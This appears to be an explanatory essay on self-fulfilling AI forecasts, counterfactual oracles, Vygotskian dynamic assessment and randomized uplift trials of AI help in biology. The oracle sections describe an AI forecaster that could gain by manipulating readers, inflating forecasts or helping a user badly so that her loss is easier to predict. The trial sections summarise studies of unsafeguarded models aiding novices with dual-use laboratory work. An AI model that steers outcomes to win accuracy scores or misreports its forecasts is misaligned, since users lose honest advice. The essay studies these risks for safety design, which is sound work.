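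Even a rule that produces accurate forecasts can favor one accurate forecast over another. In case two, forecasts of 20% and 80% have the same average squared error, 0.16. If the confident forecast led to a 70% chance instead of 80%, the accurate forecasts would be 20% and 70%, with average squared errors of 0.16 and 0.21. The score would then reward the assistant for telling Ana that she will probably lose, because her defeat would be easier to predict than her victory.

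*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) addresses the weakness of stable models by minimizing performative risk directly. Perdomo's later paper shows how bad a stable forecast can be, using an example in which the true chance is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. Forecasts near 50% match results almost perfectly on average, yet they have nearly the largest squared error possible, while forecasts of 0% or 100% have the smallest. This is a good argument against treating calibration as the whole goal, but minimizing squared error is no better as a goal for advice, because convincing Ana that she is bound to lose would reduce the error as much as convincing her that she is bound to win.

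Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that hold the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast, which removes the reward for steering the outcome. The forecasts are then accurate or nearly so, but when several forecasts would be accurate, which one the model gives depends on accidents such as its initial parameters. Ana might hear 20% or 80% as a result.

When Ana gets a separate forecast for each option, such as 30% alone and 80% with help, only the forecast for the option she chooses can be tested. A forecaster can therefore gain by misreporting. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses an earlier proof that a single forecaster's conditional predictions can't reliably guide a decision maker to the best action. One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen at random, but a plaintiff is unlikely to accept that. The paper proposes having several forecasters compete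 instead.

### Choosing between two accurate forecasts

In case two, the assistant can truthfully tell Ana either 20% or 80%, so it can't choose between them on accuracy. Philosophers have discussed a similar choice since William James's essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*, in which a climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it and has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, he'll probably make it, but if he doubts himself, he'll hesitate and fall. James concludes that the climber should believe he will succeed, because believing it helps make it true.

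*Evidentialists* object that only evidence can justify a belief. The climber has a good reason to want the belief, but wanting it doesn't make it likely to be true. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, describe the general worry that moral considerations seem to be the wrong kind of reason for holding a belief, because they don't bear on whether it is true.

This objection is weaker in case two than it first appears. Before the climber makes up his mind, the evidence suggests that he'll probably succeed if he is confident and probably fail if he isn't, so whichever belief he adopts will fit the evidence. An evidentialist can reply that the climber still has to adopt the belief before the evidence for it exists. Ana's assistant has an easier task, because it doesn't need to make itself believe anything. If it knows how she'll react, it can say "80%" and expect that to be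 true as soon as she hears it.

The higher forecast may still leave Ana worse off than hearing 20% and staying at home, if it persuades her to spend ten evenings and a filing fee pursuing a small sum. The assistant could let her decide by telling her that she has an 80% chance if she prepares and a 20% chance if she doesn't, much like the conditional advice that suited Professor Procrastinate.

The evidentialist objection applies fully in case one. The honest forecast is 60%, while announcing 100% would raise Ana's chance to 80%, so the lie would help her at least once. But the rule f depends on how much she believes the assistant. If she learns that it inflates its forecasts, the next one will help her less.

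In *Believing in Others*, Paul and Morton defend a limited kind of optimism that still respects evidence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that practical benefits are never reasons for a belief. But people also need standards for how much evidence should change their minds, which Paul and Morton call evidential thresholds. They argue that a concern for truth alone often leaves several reasonable thresholds to choose from, especially for predictions about what someone will do over a long period. Practical and ethical considerations can then decide among them.

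Forecasts about our own goals can change what they predict. Someone who sharply revises her expectations after every setback will tend to give up on difficult projects, so she may reasonably require more evidence than a stranger would before concluding that she'll fail. If Ana loses one early motion, an onlooker might conclude that she will fail, while she reasonably thinks it is too early to tell. But she still can't ignore evidence that no reasonable person could dispute.

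Paul and Morton think we may extend the same optimism to friends and students but have no duty to. They consider the argument that respect for other people requires optimism about everyone's goals, but point out that many goals compete. If Ana and her landlord both ask the assistant about their hearing, it can't be optimistic about both. Paul and Morton also see value in having some friends who share our hopes and others who watch for warning signs. Someone whose only adviser is an optimistic assistant would have nobody to help them plan for defeat.

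They do think we can wrong people close to us by doubting their commitment without good evidence. If Ana says she will prepare for ten evenings, a friend should normally believe she means it, even if she has abandoned similar plans before. But the friend should judge from the evidence whether ten evenings will be enough, because that depends on her abilities and circumstances.

Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015) deals with a stronger case, in which someone promises to succeed or invites others to rely on them. As Paul and Morton describe his view, if that person is trustworthy, we should trust them by accepting their answer as our own. Paul and Morton want an account that also covers people who have promised nothing, which is closer to Ana's position when she asks an assistant about her chances.

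Paul and Morton also discuss "positive spin", as when a supervisor reminds a student with several journal rejections that referees can be careless or biased. They doubt that the supervisor must share the optimistic belief to encourage it, but they rule out lying, withholding evidence and encouraging hopeless projects. Many people would want an AI assistant to follow a stricter standard. A student can usually tell when a supervisor is being kind and allow for it, whereas Ana may take a percentage from an assistant literally.

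Other philosophers disagree about how far friendship can affect belief. Keller (2018), in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, argues that friendship gives us reasons for belief that can compete with the evidence. Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, proposes that we instead owe our friends acceptance, which means keeping a contrary belief from guiding our thinking and actions in the usual way. An assistant could do something similar by keeping its estimate at 20%, saying so if asked, and still helping Ana prepare as though she were going to win. An assistant owes Ana less loyalty than a friend does, but it can help her this way without saying anything false.

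### The counterfactual oracle

A forecast that nobody reads can't change what it predicts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this fact in a design meant to get useful answers from an "oracle", a very capable AI that only answers questions, without giving it a reason to manipulate its readers.

Their *counterfactual oracle* produces a forecast, which a random event then hides with a small probability. If the forecast stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the forecast against it. If people see the forecast, the oracle gets no score. The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the outcome, o is the forecast, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 otherwise.

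The oracle can earn a score only when its forecast is hidden, so it does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It reports E(F | E), the expected outcome given the hiding event E. It gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast, because people can act only on forecasts that earn no score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed profit. When investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the network was not trained to give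 it.

For the same reason, the design works for forecasting unaided ability but not assisted ability. Suppose the oracle's answer to Ana would include both a forecast and help with her claim. When the system hides the answer, she gets neither and wins 30% of the time, so the oracle learns to forecast 30%. If she reads that answer and uses the help right up to the hearing, her chance is 75%. More training won't correct this forecast, because the oracle is scored only on cases where Ana didn't have its help.

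Even the 30% depends on what Ana does when she gets no answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then forecast a world in which people had read the second's answer. If Ana opened another company's assistant, the oracle would be estimating her chance with that assistant's help instead of her chance alone.

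*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only inside the AI's planning model, so no real user has to go without one. It also points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that turn out wrong because we acted on them. A warning that Ana will lose because she has no photographs of the flat is most useful if she then finds some. A counterfactual oracle can give such a warning because it forecasts what would happen if she never heard it.

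To estimate assisted ability, a designer could hide the forecast from Ana but still give her the help. Her result would then show how she does with the assistant, without any effect from hearing her chances. But if one system both made the forecast and gave the help, it could improve its accuracy score by making her result more predictable, for instance by helping so badly that she was sure to lose. The designer would need one system to make the forecast and another, not scored on the forecast's accuracy, to give the help.

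## Tests that include help: Vygotsky and dynamic assessment

Most exams treat help as cheating, so they measure unaided ability. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that this leaves out much of what teachers need to know about a child. His *The Interaction Between Learning and Development*, a chapter of the posthumous collection *Mind in Society* (1978), illustrates this with two ten-year-olds. Working alone, both can solve problems meant for eight-year-olds but nothing harder, so an ordinary test gives them the same mental age. An examiner then helps them, perhaps by demonstrating a method, starting a solution for the child to finish, or asking leading questions. With that help, one child can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds.

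Vygotsky calls the distance between the two levels the zone of proximal development. It is four years for one child and one year for the other. These numbers are hypothetical, and they differ in a newer translation, *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017). There, both children have a mental age of seven, and with help one reaches nine and the other seven and a half.

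### What Vygotsky thought the difference measured

Vygotsky argues that what a child does alone shows which mental functions have matured, and what she does with help shows which are still maturing. He compares the matured functions to fruits and the maturing ones to buds. He predicts that a child will be able to do alone tomorrow what she can do with help today. In the notation Y(before, during) from Ana's case, he expects a child who succeeds now under Y(no help, guidance) to succeed later under Y(guidance, no help).

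Vygotsky argued that a test with help still measures the child, not just the helper, because people can imitate only what they are close to understanding. A child who is stuck on an arithmetic problem may grasp the solution as soon as the teacher works it on the board, but no number of demonstrations would get her to understand higher mathematics. This argument holds only if the child has to follow the solution. If two ten-year-olds could copy finished answers from an AI, both would reach the AI's level, and the test would no longer tell them apart.

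Vygotsky supports the forecast with research by the American psychologist Dorothea McCarthy. She found that children aged three to five could do some things only under guidance or in groups, and could do them alone by the age of five to seven. This fits the forecast for children in general, but it doesn't show whether a child who gets unusually far with help will go on to learn unusually fast, which is what a teacher would want to know about the two ten-year-olds.

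In *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, Chaiklin (2003) argues that Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" concerns how children pass from one period of development to the next, and the mental functions that have to mature for that to happen. Helping a child with a task is a way to find out which functions are maturing. Many educators now use the term for any set of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. Chaiklin argues that this use misses Vygotsky's point, and suggests that people who mean help with a particular skill should use another word, such as scaffolding.

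The newer translation supports this reading. Vygotsky contrasts an adult learning to type with a child learning to write. Typing draws on abilities the adult already has and changes little else about how they think, whereas writing sets off new development in the child. Ana's small-claims case is probably closer to typing. Her chances with and without the assistant still differ by 45 points, but Vygotsky's theory gives no reason to expect that gap to close by itself, so a forecast that she will soon manage alone needs separate evidence.

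### Scaffolding, and the rule for adjusting it

The word "scaffolding" comes from a study of tutoring that didn't cite Vygotsky. In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) watched one tutor help 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in physically only when spoken suggestions failed. The tutor decided how much help to give next based on whether the child's last move had worked.

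Wood, Bruner and Ross describe six things the tutor did:

- got the child interested in the task
- simplified it by cutting down the number of choices
- kept the child working towards the goal
- pointed out features that mattered, such as a mismatch between two blocks
- kept frustration under control
- demonstrated solutions

The tutor worked hard to hold the attention of three-year-olds, mostly prompted and corrected the four-year-olds, and for many five-year-olds did little more than confirm that they were right. Like scaffolding on a building, the help is meant to be removed as the learner becomes able to do without it, a process educators call fading.

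The 1976 study described a single tutor and had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that this way of tutoring worked better than another. A 1978 follow-up compared a simple rule, giving more help after a failure and less after a success, with three other methods: demonstrating the task, giving only spoken instructions, and switching between the least and the most help. Children taught with the rule seemed to do far better, but each group had only eight children.

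Nobody repeated the experiment directly for more than forty years. Then Nienke Smit and colleagues at Utrecht University ran it again with 285 children at 26 locations, having preregistered their hypotheses. Hendrick reports in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that children whose tutors followed the rule did no better than the others. The tutors kept to the rule 69% of the time, compared with 70% in the original study, and results for the three comparison methods closely matched those from 1978. The 1978 result that didn't match came from a group of eight children, who had attempted the task far more often than the children in the new study. They may have been unusually keen.

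All the children in the new study received some kind of help, so it doesn't show that help or fading is useless. Smit also suspects that three-year-olds may struggle to focus on a shared task long enough to benefit. But the result counts against a rule that would be easy to build into an AI tutor. The rule requires someone to decide what counts as failing, and it isn't obvious whether a child who sits looking at the blocks has failed or is thinking. David Wood, who led the 1978 experiment, later wrote that he no longer thought it fairly simple to know when a tutor should intervene.

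### Test, teach, retest

Psychologists developed Vygotsky's proposal into a family of methods called dynamic assessment. In the most familiar format, the learner takes a test alone, an examiner teaches the skills it involves, and the learner then takes a similar test alone. The examiner may report the second score, the gain, or a description of how the learner responded to teaching. This format measures what the learner can do alone after help, and it provides little evidence of how well they would do with the examiner still helping.

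In the version of dynamic assessment associated with the psychologist Reuven Feuerstein, examiners adapt their teaching to each learner. This can reveal a lot about why someone is stuck, but it makes scores hard to compare. A child will do better with a patient, inventive examiner than with a tired one. Even with the same examiner, if one child improves by ten points and another by five, the first may have learned more readily or may just have had better teaching. Vygotsky's own example has this weakness, since he allows different examiners to help in different ways.

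Gains are also harder to measure than scores. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. If the scores on two tests are equally spread out, the reliability of the gain is

(average reliability of the two tests − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the two scores. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.8, which is respectable, and the scores correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the gain is then 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in gains is noise. The zone of proximal development is itself a difference between two measured levels, so it has the same problem.

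Measured gains are more reliable when learners differ in how much they gain from teaching, because their first scores then predict their second scores less well. If the correlation between the two scores falls to 0.4, the reliability of the gain doubles to 0.67. People also tend to do better on a second test just because they have seen the first, so an examiner who wants to attribute the improvement to the teaching needs a group that takes both tests without being taught in between.

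### Counting hints

In the 1980s the American psychologists Ann Brown, Joseph Campione and Roberta Ferrara developed a method that counts hints instead of subtracting one score from another. The examiner has a fixed list, running from vague to explicit, and gives the next hint only when the learner is stuck. The score is the number of hints the learner needs before solving one type of problem alone. The examiner then sets new types of problem to see whether the learning transfers, and counts hints on those too.

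One of their tasks was to continue a series of letters. I made up the example series C M D N E O F P, as well as the hints and scores below.

 The next two letters are G and Q, because two alphabetical runs alternate. The hints might go like this:

1. Look for a pattern in the letters.
2. There may be two series mixed together.
3. Read every other letter, starting with C.
4. Now read the letters you skipped: M, N, O, P.
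5. The answer is G and Q, and here is why.

Mia and Leo each solve 3 of 10 such puzzles alone. They then work through more puzzles with hints until each solves two in a row without hints.

| | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone at the start | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Hints on each practice puzzle | 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Total hints in practice | 7 | 19 |
| Hints on a new kind of puzzle | 1 | 4 |

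An ordinary test at the start would rate them equal, and so might a retest at the end, since both can now do these puzzles alone. The hint counts show that Leo needed much more help to learn them. In the new kind of puzzle, one of the runs goes backwards, as in C P D O E N F M. Mia needs one hint to adapt, and Leo needs four.

The transfer puzzles matter because someone can learn a routine without understanding it. A third learner might need only 7 hints in practice, as Mia did, but all 5 on the backwards puzzle. Campione and Brown found that the number of hints children needed on transfer problems predicted their later improvement better than the number they needed during the original learning.

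A fixed list of hints resolves part of the complaint about examiners, because every learner gets the same hints in the same order. Learners still receive different amounts of help, but that difference is now the score. However, the hints may not fit the learner's mistake. Suppose Leo saw at once that there were two series but had the order of the alphabet wrong. He would learn nothing new from the first three hints, but all three would count against his score. An examiner who was free to respond could have corrected him in one sentence.

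Adding up hints also treats them as equal, although being told the answer helps much more than being told to look for a pattern. And a learner who succeeds after the third hint has also had the first two and extra time to think, so the count doesn't show what the third hint would have done by itself.

### Whether assisted scores predict later learning

The main review of this question is *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* by Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008), which covers 24 studies and pools correlations from 15 of them. Dynamic assessment predicted achievement better than traditional tests only in some conditions. It was more predictive when the feedback was standardized than when it depended on the student's responses, and more predictive for students with disabilities than for other students. It also predicted results on later dynamic assessments and tests of specific content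 better than it predicted teachers' judgments or results on tests that rank students against their peers.

The last of these results calls for some caution. One dynamic test may predict another partly because the two share a format, and some people may just be good at using an examiner's hints.

A test with help can also predict later learning well but add little to what an ordinary test already predicts. Suppose each test correlates at 0.6 with later learning, so that each alone accounts for 36% of the variation in it. If the two tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, together they account for about 42%. The test with help then adds about 6 percentage points, which may not justify an hour of an examiner's time with every child.

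Some studies find that dynamic assessment can improve on the predictions of conventional tests. Fuchs and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Assessment of Algebraic Learning in Predicting Third Graders' Development of Mathematical Problem Solving*, tested 122 children on language, reasoning, attention and mathematics, and on how readily they learned some basic algebra with help. The children then had 16 weeks of lessons on word problems, in either a conventional or a specially designed course. For problems close to those in the lessons, the course a child had taken was enough to predict the results. For less familiar problems, the algebra learning score helped to predict the results even after the researchers accounted for the ordinary tests. *Dynamic Assessment as a Predictor of Reading Development* (2023), a systematic review by Dixon and colleagues, also found cases where dynamic tests of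 early reading skills improved on conventional ones.

These results concern children learning school subjects from a person who follows a plan. They make it reasonable to expect Mia to learn the next topic faster than Leo, but they are much weaker grounds for predicting how an adult like Ana will do in court after a month with a chatbot.

### Graded hints and language models

Dynamic assessment has never been common, largely because a trained examiner needs a long time to test one person. A language model could do the same work cheaply, and could also respond to Leo's actual mistake. But if it words its hints differently for each learner, they no longer get the same test, and a model that gives away the answer in its first hint will make a weak learner look like a strong one. One compromise would be for people to write the hints and for the model only to decide when the learner needs the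 next one.

The order of the hints needs testing as well. In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024) gave 12 beginners a tool with four levels of hint, from general advice in words to specific code. General advice alone was sometimes useless or misleading, especially for students who needed to know the next step or fix their syntax. Adding a code example with comments helped more. A student who fails after a vague hint may have received a bad hint, so it would be a mistake to count the failure against her.

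Cui and Sachan found a similar problem when they treated language models as the learners in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025). They sorted questions into those a model could answer directly, those it could answer only after seeing worked examples in its prompt, and those it couldn't answer even then. The middle group is the model's "zone". They tested eight Llama models on school mathematics and on judging whether a text was for or against something.

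The size of the zone depended heavily on the examples. Cui and Sachan searched for the ones that made the correct answer most likely, which requires already knowing the answer. A standard automatic method of choosing examples left accuracy about 20% lower on average. Even their search could miss better examples, so models may have been able to answer some of the questions that seemed too hard even with help. Similarly, a person who fails with the help we tried might succeed with different help. Examples also caused models to get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly alone, so more help doesn't always improve the result.

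A worked example in a prompt has no effect once the prompt is gone, so it doesn't help the model do the task alone tomorrow. Training, however, changes the model itself. When Cui and Sachan prioritized questions in the zone of proximal development during training, results improved. The questions a model could learn from examples also tended to be ones it could learn in training. This is close to what Vygotsky predicted for children, though it isn't evidence about children.

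### Help that never fades

Unlike a human tutor, an AI assistant can be available for every problem. In *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning*, dos Santos and Birdwell (2025) argue that this can turn the zone of proximal development into a "zone of no development". They divide tasks into those the learner can do alone, those she can do with help, and those she can't do even with help. Constant AI help shrinks the third group, so she seems able to do more. But the first group grows only when she has to recall, struggle and correct her own mistakes. If the AI always spares her that effort, the first group stops growing, and she may not notice, because fluent explanations and finished answers feel like understanding.

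As a remedy, they propose a teaching method that withdraws help on a schedule, with students first asking an AI questions and later having to work with pencil and paper. They also want exams without AI, and regard fading out help as an ethical duty of the teacher.

Dos Santos and Birdwell make a conceptual argument and present no data for it. Its weakest step is the inference that help that is always available always replaces effort. An assistant could be available every day and give only hints, as in the month that raised Ana's chance of winning alone from 30% to 55%. It could also do all the work for a single week and then be withdrawn, and that temporary help would teach her very little. Trials of AI tutors are a better guide than the shape of the diagram to how much is lost in practice.

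Vygotsky doesn't clearly support the view that all help should end. Elsewhere in *Mind in Society*, he describes how people come to do in their heads what they first did with external signs, such as memory aids. He adds that for many functions the external stage is the final one. Many competent adults, for example, never stop using a calendar. An assistant that drafts legal arguments replaces far more thinking than a calendar does, but both raise the question of which abilities a person needs to have without the tool.

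A teacher makes that choice for students, who have more or less agreed to it by enrolling, but Ana has made no such agreement. If she will bring only one claim in her life and can use the assistant throughout, she loses little by never learning to manage without it. If the court bans phones, or if she hopes to advise other tenants, she has good reason to want the hints to end before the hearing.

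## Randomized trials comparing people with and without AI

An uplift trial uses other people to estimate the result that nobody can observe in Ana. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose which of them get the AI, give everyone the same task and compare the two groups. Random assignment should make the groups about equal at the start in talent, patience and even traits nobody thought to measure. If the group with AI does better by more than chance would explain, the AI is probably the reason.

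These trials have influenced safety decisions mainly in biosecurity, where developers want to know whether a model would let a novice do dangerous work that used to need an expert. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with running one. The early trials were very small. In Anthropic's, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic found notable uplift in its early trials, which helped persuade the company to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

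### From random assignment to scoring

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory ran in summer 2025 at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's design in unusual detail, which makes it a good guide to the method.

The team publicly registered its main outcome before the participants began. This matters because a long trial produces many numbers, and some will look impressive by luck. If an AI made no difference and researchers checked twenty unrelated measures, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test.

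An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The statistician used a public source of random numbers and a starting time fixed in advance so that nobody could influence the assignment. Everyone had already taken the same four-hour course on using AI, so the groups differed in their access to AI but not in their training.

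The internet group could use search engines, textbooks, videos and forums, but couldn't post questions. The team blocked AI tools on the group's devices and the network. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, which is likely to be less than it would help people with no other resources.

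Participants knew whether they had AI, because a chatbot has no equivalent of the dummy pill that a drug trial can give its comparison group. The people scoring the work didn't know which group each sample came from, because participants submitted samples under code names and two couriers mixed the groups' samples together before handing them over. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before learning who was in which group. The change would look suspicious if they had already seen which group it favored.

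The main analysis also kept everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. About 25 people quit or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as not finishing. Excluding them could have skewed the comparison, because if struggling participants were more likely to quit one group, those who remained in it would look better than they should.

### The Active Site trial

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task, but no instructions and no one to teach them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

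| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture task, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Cell culture task, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but two more successes would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times that of the group without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

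Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer people finished in either group, so the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. Nine successes are too few to prove that AI gave novices no help.

The cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, provides clearer evidence because more than half of the participants completed it. The AI group's completion rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, and it finished about six days sooner. A lead that large would occur about 6% of the time if AI made no difference, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, the lead was 17 points and statistically significant. Randomization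 protects that comparison less, since having AI might affect attendance, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12).

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so results from one task inform the estimates for the others. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after the low completion rates were clear, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But the planned comparison used so little of the data from the eight weeks that some analysis of this kind was needed.

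The results for intermediate steps were similar. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the group without AI. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can complete a late step without the earlier ones. A group that gets a few more people through the early steps will tend to stay ahead on the later ones.

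How much this early lead matters depends on how long people have. If the AI group was simply working faster, more of them might have finished given another two months, but the lead matters little if everyone eventually stalls at the same difficult step. The trial does not show which is the case, and a person with harmful intentions may not have to stop after eight weeks.

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

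### Where the AI's advice was wrong

A natural explanation for the low completion rates is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Results from one task seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed it, so the hands-on work appeared to be the obstacle.

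Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a different account in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND, they read the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another 4 had the right combination but chose a method that couldn't work. That left 29 with any chance of success once the hands-on part began.

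Twelve of the 56 novices succeeded (21%), but all 12 were among the 29 who started with a workable plan, a success rate of 41% for that group. By that measure, novices with a workable plan were fairly good at carrying it out. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper estimate because nobody knows how the others would have done with a workable plan. The people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

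The models often gave wrong advice about which materials and method to use, and novices could not easily tell. An AI should have been useful at this step, because it required no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They expect trials with newer models to find greater uplift.

This seems likely, but better advice from the AI doesn't by itself show that users would succeed. Some of the 31 people whose plans couldn't work would presumably have failed later for other reasons. The reanalysis does weaken one reassuring reading of the trial, that the need for practical skill protects against misuse however good the models become. If wrong advice caused much of the failure, some of that protection would disappear as the advice improves.

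### A larger effect on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford or UC Berkeley, found a much bigger effect than Active Site did in a study published the same month. Their novices answered difficult biology questions and did related programming tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Overall, they report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

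The headline figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Its interval is for an odds ratio, and the rise in accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17% gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. Most readers would take the figure to mean how many times as accurate people were with AI, but that ratio is about 3.4. The effect is large either way, though people with AI still got most answers wrong.

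Participants with AI were also too sure of themselves. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without it. If someone in this position told an assistant "I've got this now," that would be poor evidence of what they can do.

The study randomly assigned people to work with or without AI in only one of its two groups. That group had 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, who did the long tasks, usually one each. The other group had 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered the shorter questions over two months, switching between having AI and not having it in a fixed order.

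Switching compares people with themselves, so a clever participant can't skew the result by landing in one group. But it relies on causal transience, the assumption that earlier help has no lasting effect, which already failed for Ana. Someone who learns a fact from AI on Monday can use it without AI on Tuesday, and this would make the AI look less helpful than it was. Another ten people might also have used AI quite differently, no matter how many questions these ten answered. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

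Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on two sets of questions, 41% to 31% and 28% to 22%. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, and patience may have helped the novices as much as AI did.

AI working alone often did better than the novices who were using it. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while people with access to several models scored 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the AI's advantage, because they use the model that turned out to score best, and participants had no such ranking when choosing which model to use. On one of the sets where novices beat the experts, they also matched the average model, at 41% each.

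The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where people with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on less structured questions, but it is weak evidence that the people were adding skill, because a few participants had found that the test's questions were available online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on the test early for that reason.

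Deferring to the AI was associated with higher scores, but 83% of participants with AI tried to check what it told them. Checking is usually good practice, but a novice who overrules a correct answer loses the point. The gap between the AI's score and its users' scores therefore partly reflects correct advice that they saw but didn't use.

### How both results can be true

The computer study found a large effect, and the laboratory study found a small, uncertain one. The main difference between them is what counted as success. In the computer study, a person could score by copying the AI's answer, whereas in the laboratory someone still had to carry out what the AI suggested. Better AI doesn't explain the gap, because the two studies used many of the same models from mid-2025.

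Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 5% to 17%, and that 30% of people with a correct plan carry it out. The chance of finishing then rises from 1.5% to 5.1%. Both are 3.4-fold increases, but with 77 people in each group, about one person would finish without AI and four with it, a gap that often arises by chance. A trial of physical work can therefore miss an effect that is obvious when people only have to write the plan.

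Laboratory work also gives people feedback that a written test doesn't, because a failed attempt shows that something is wrong even when nobody explains what. Participants at Active Site could try a task as often as they liked, and someone in the internet group who began with a bad plan had weeks to find a better one. This would shrink the gap between the groups even if the AI gave good advice from the start.

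The kind of question matters too. An examiner chooses the questions and usually includes the information needed to answer them, whereas the novices at Active Site had to work out for themselves what they didn't know. They also had to spot bad advice. Deferring to the AI raised scores in the computer-based study, but people in the laboratory who followed wrong advice had no chance of finishing the task. These results seem to support opposite habits, but both make sense if the AI was more reliable on the computer-based questions than on the laboratory choices.

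A trial can also find no uplift because of what it gives the comparison group. In one long computer task, both groups of novices received the key scientific paper, and those with AI scored 53% against 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed most of the searching that AI would have made easier. They also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result needs repeating. Still, it fits the idea that AI adds less for people who already have a good source.

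Averaging the two studies into an uplift of about 2.5 would be a mistake because there is no single "uplift in biology" that both measure. One estimates how much more often people with AI answer correctly, and the other estimates how much more often they complete physical tasks.

### Anthropic's trials and its safety thresholds

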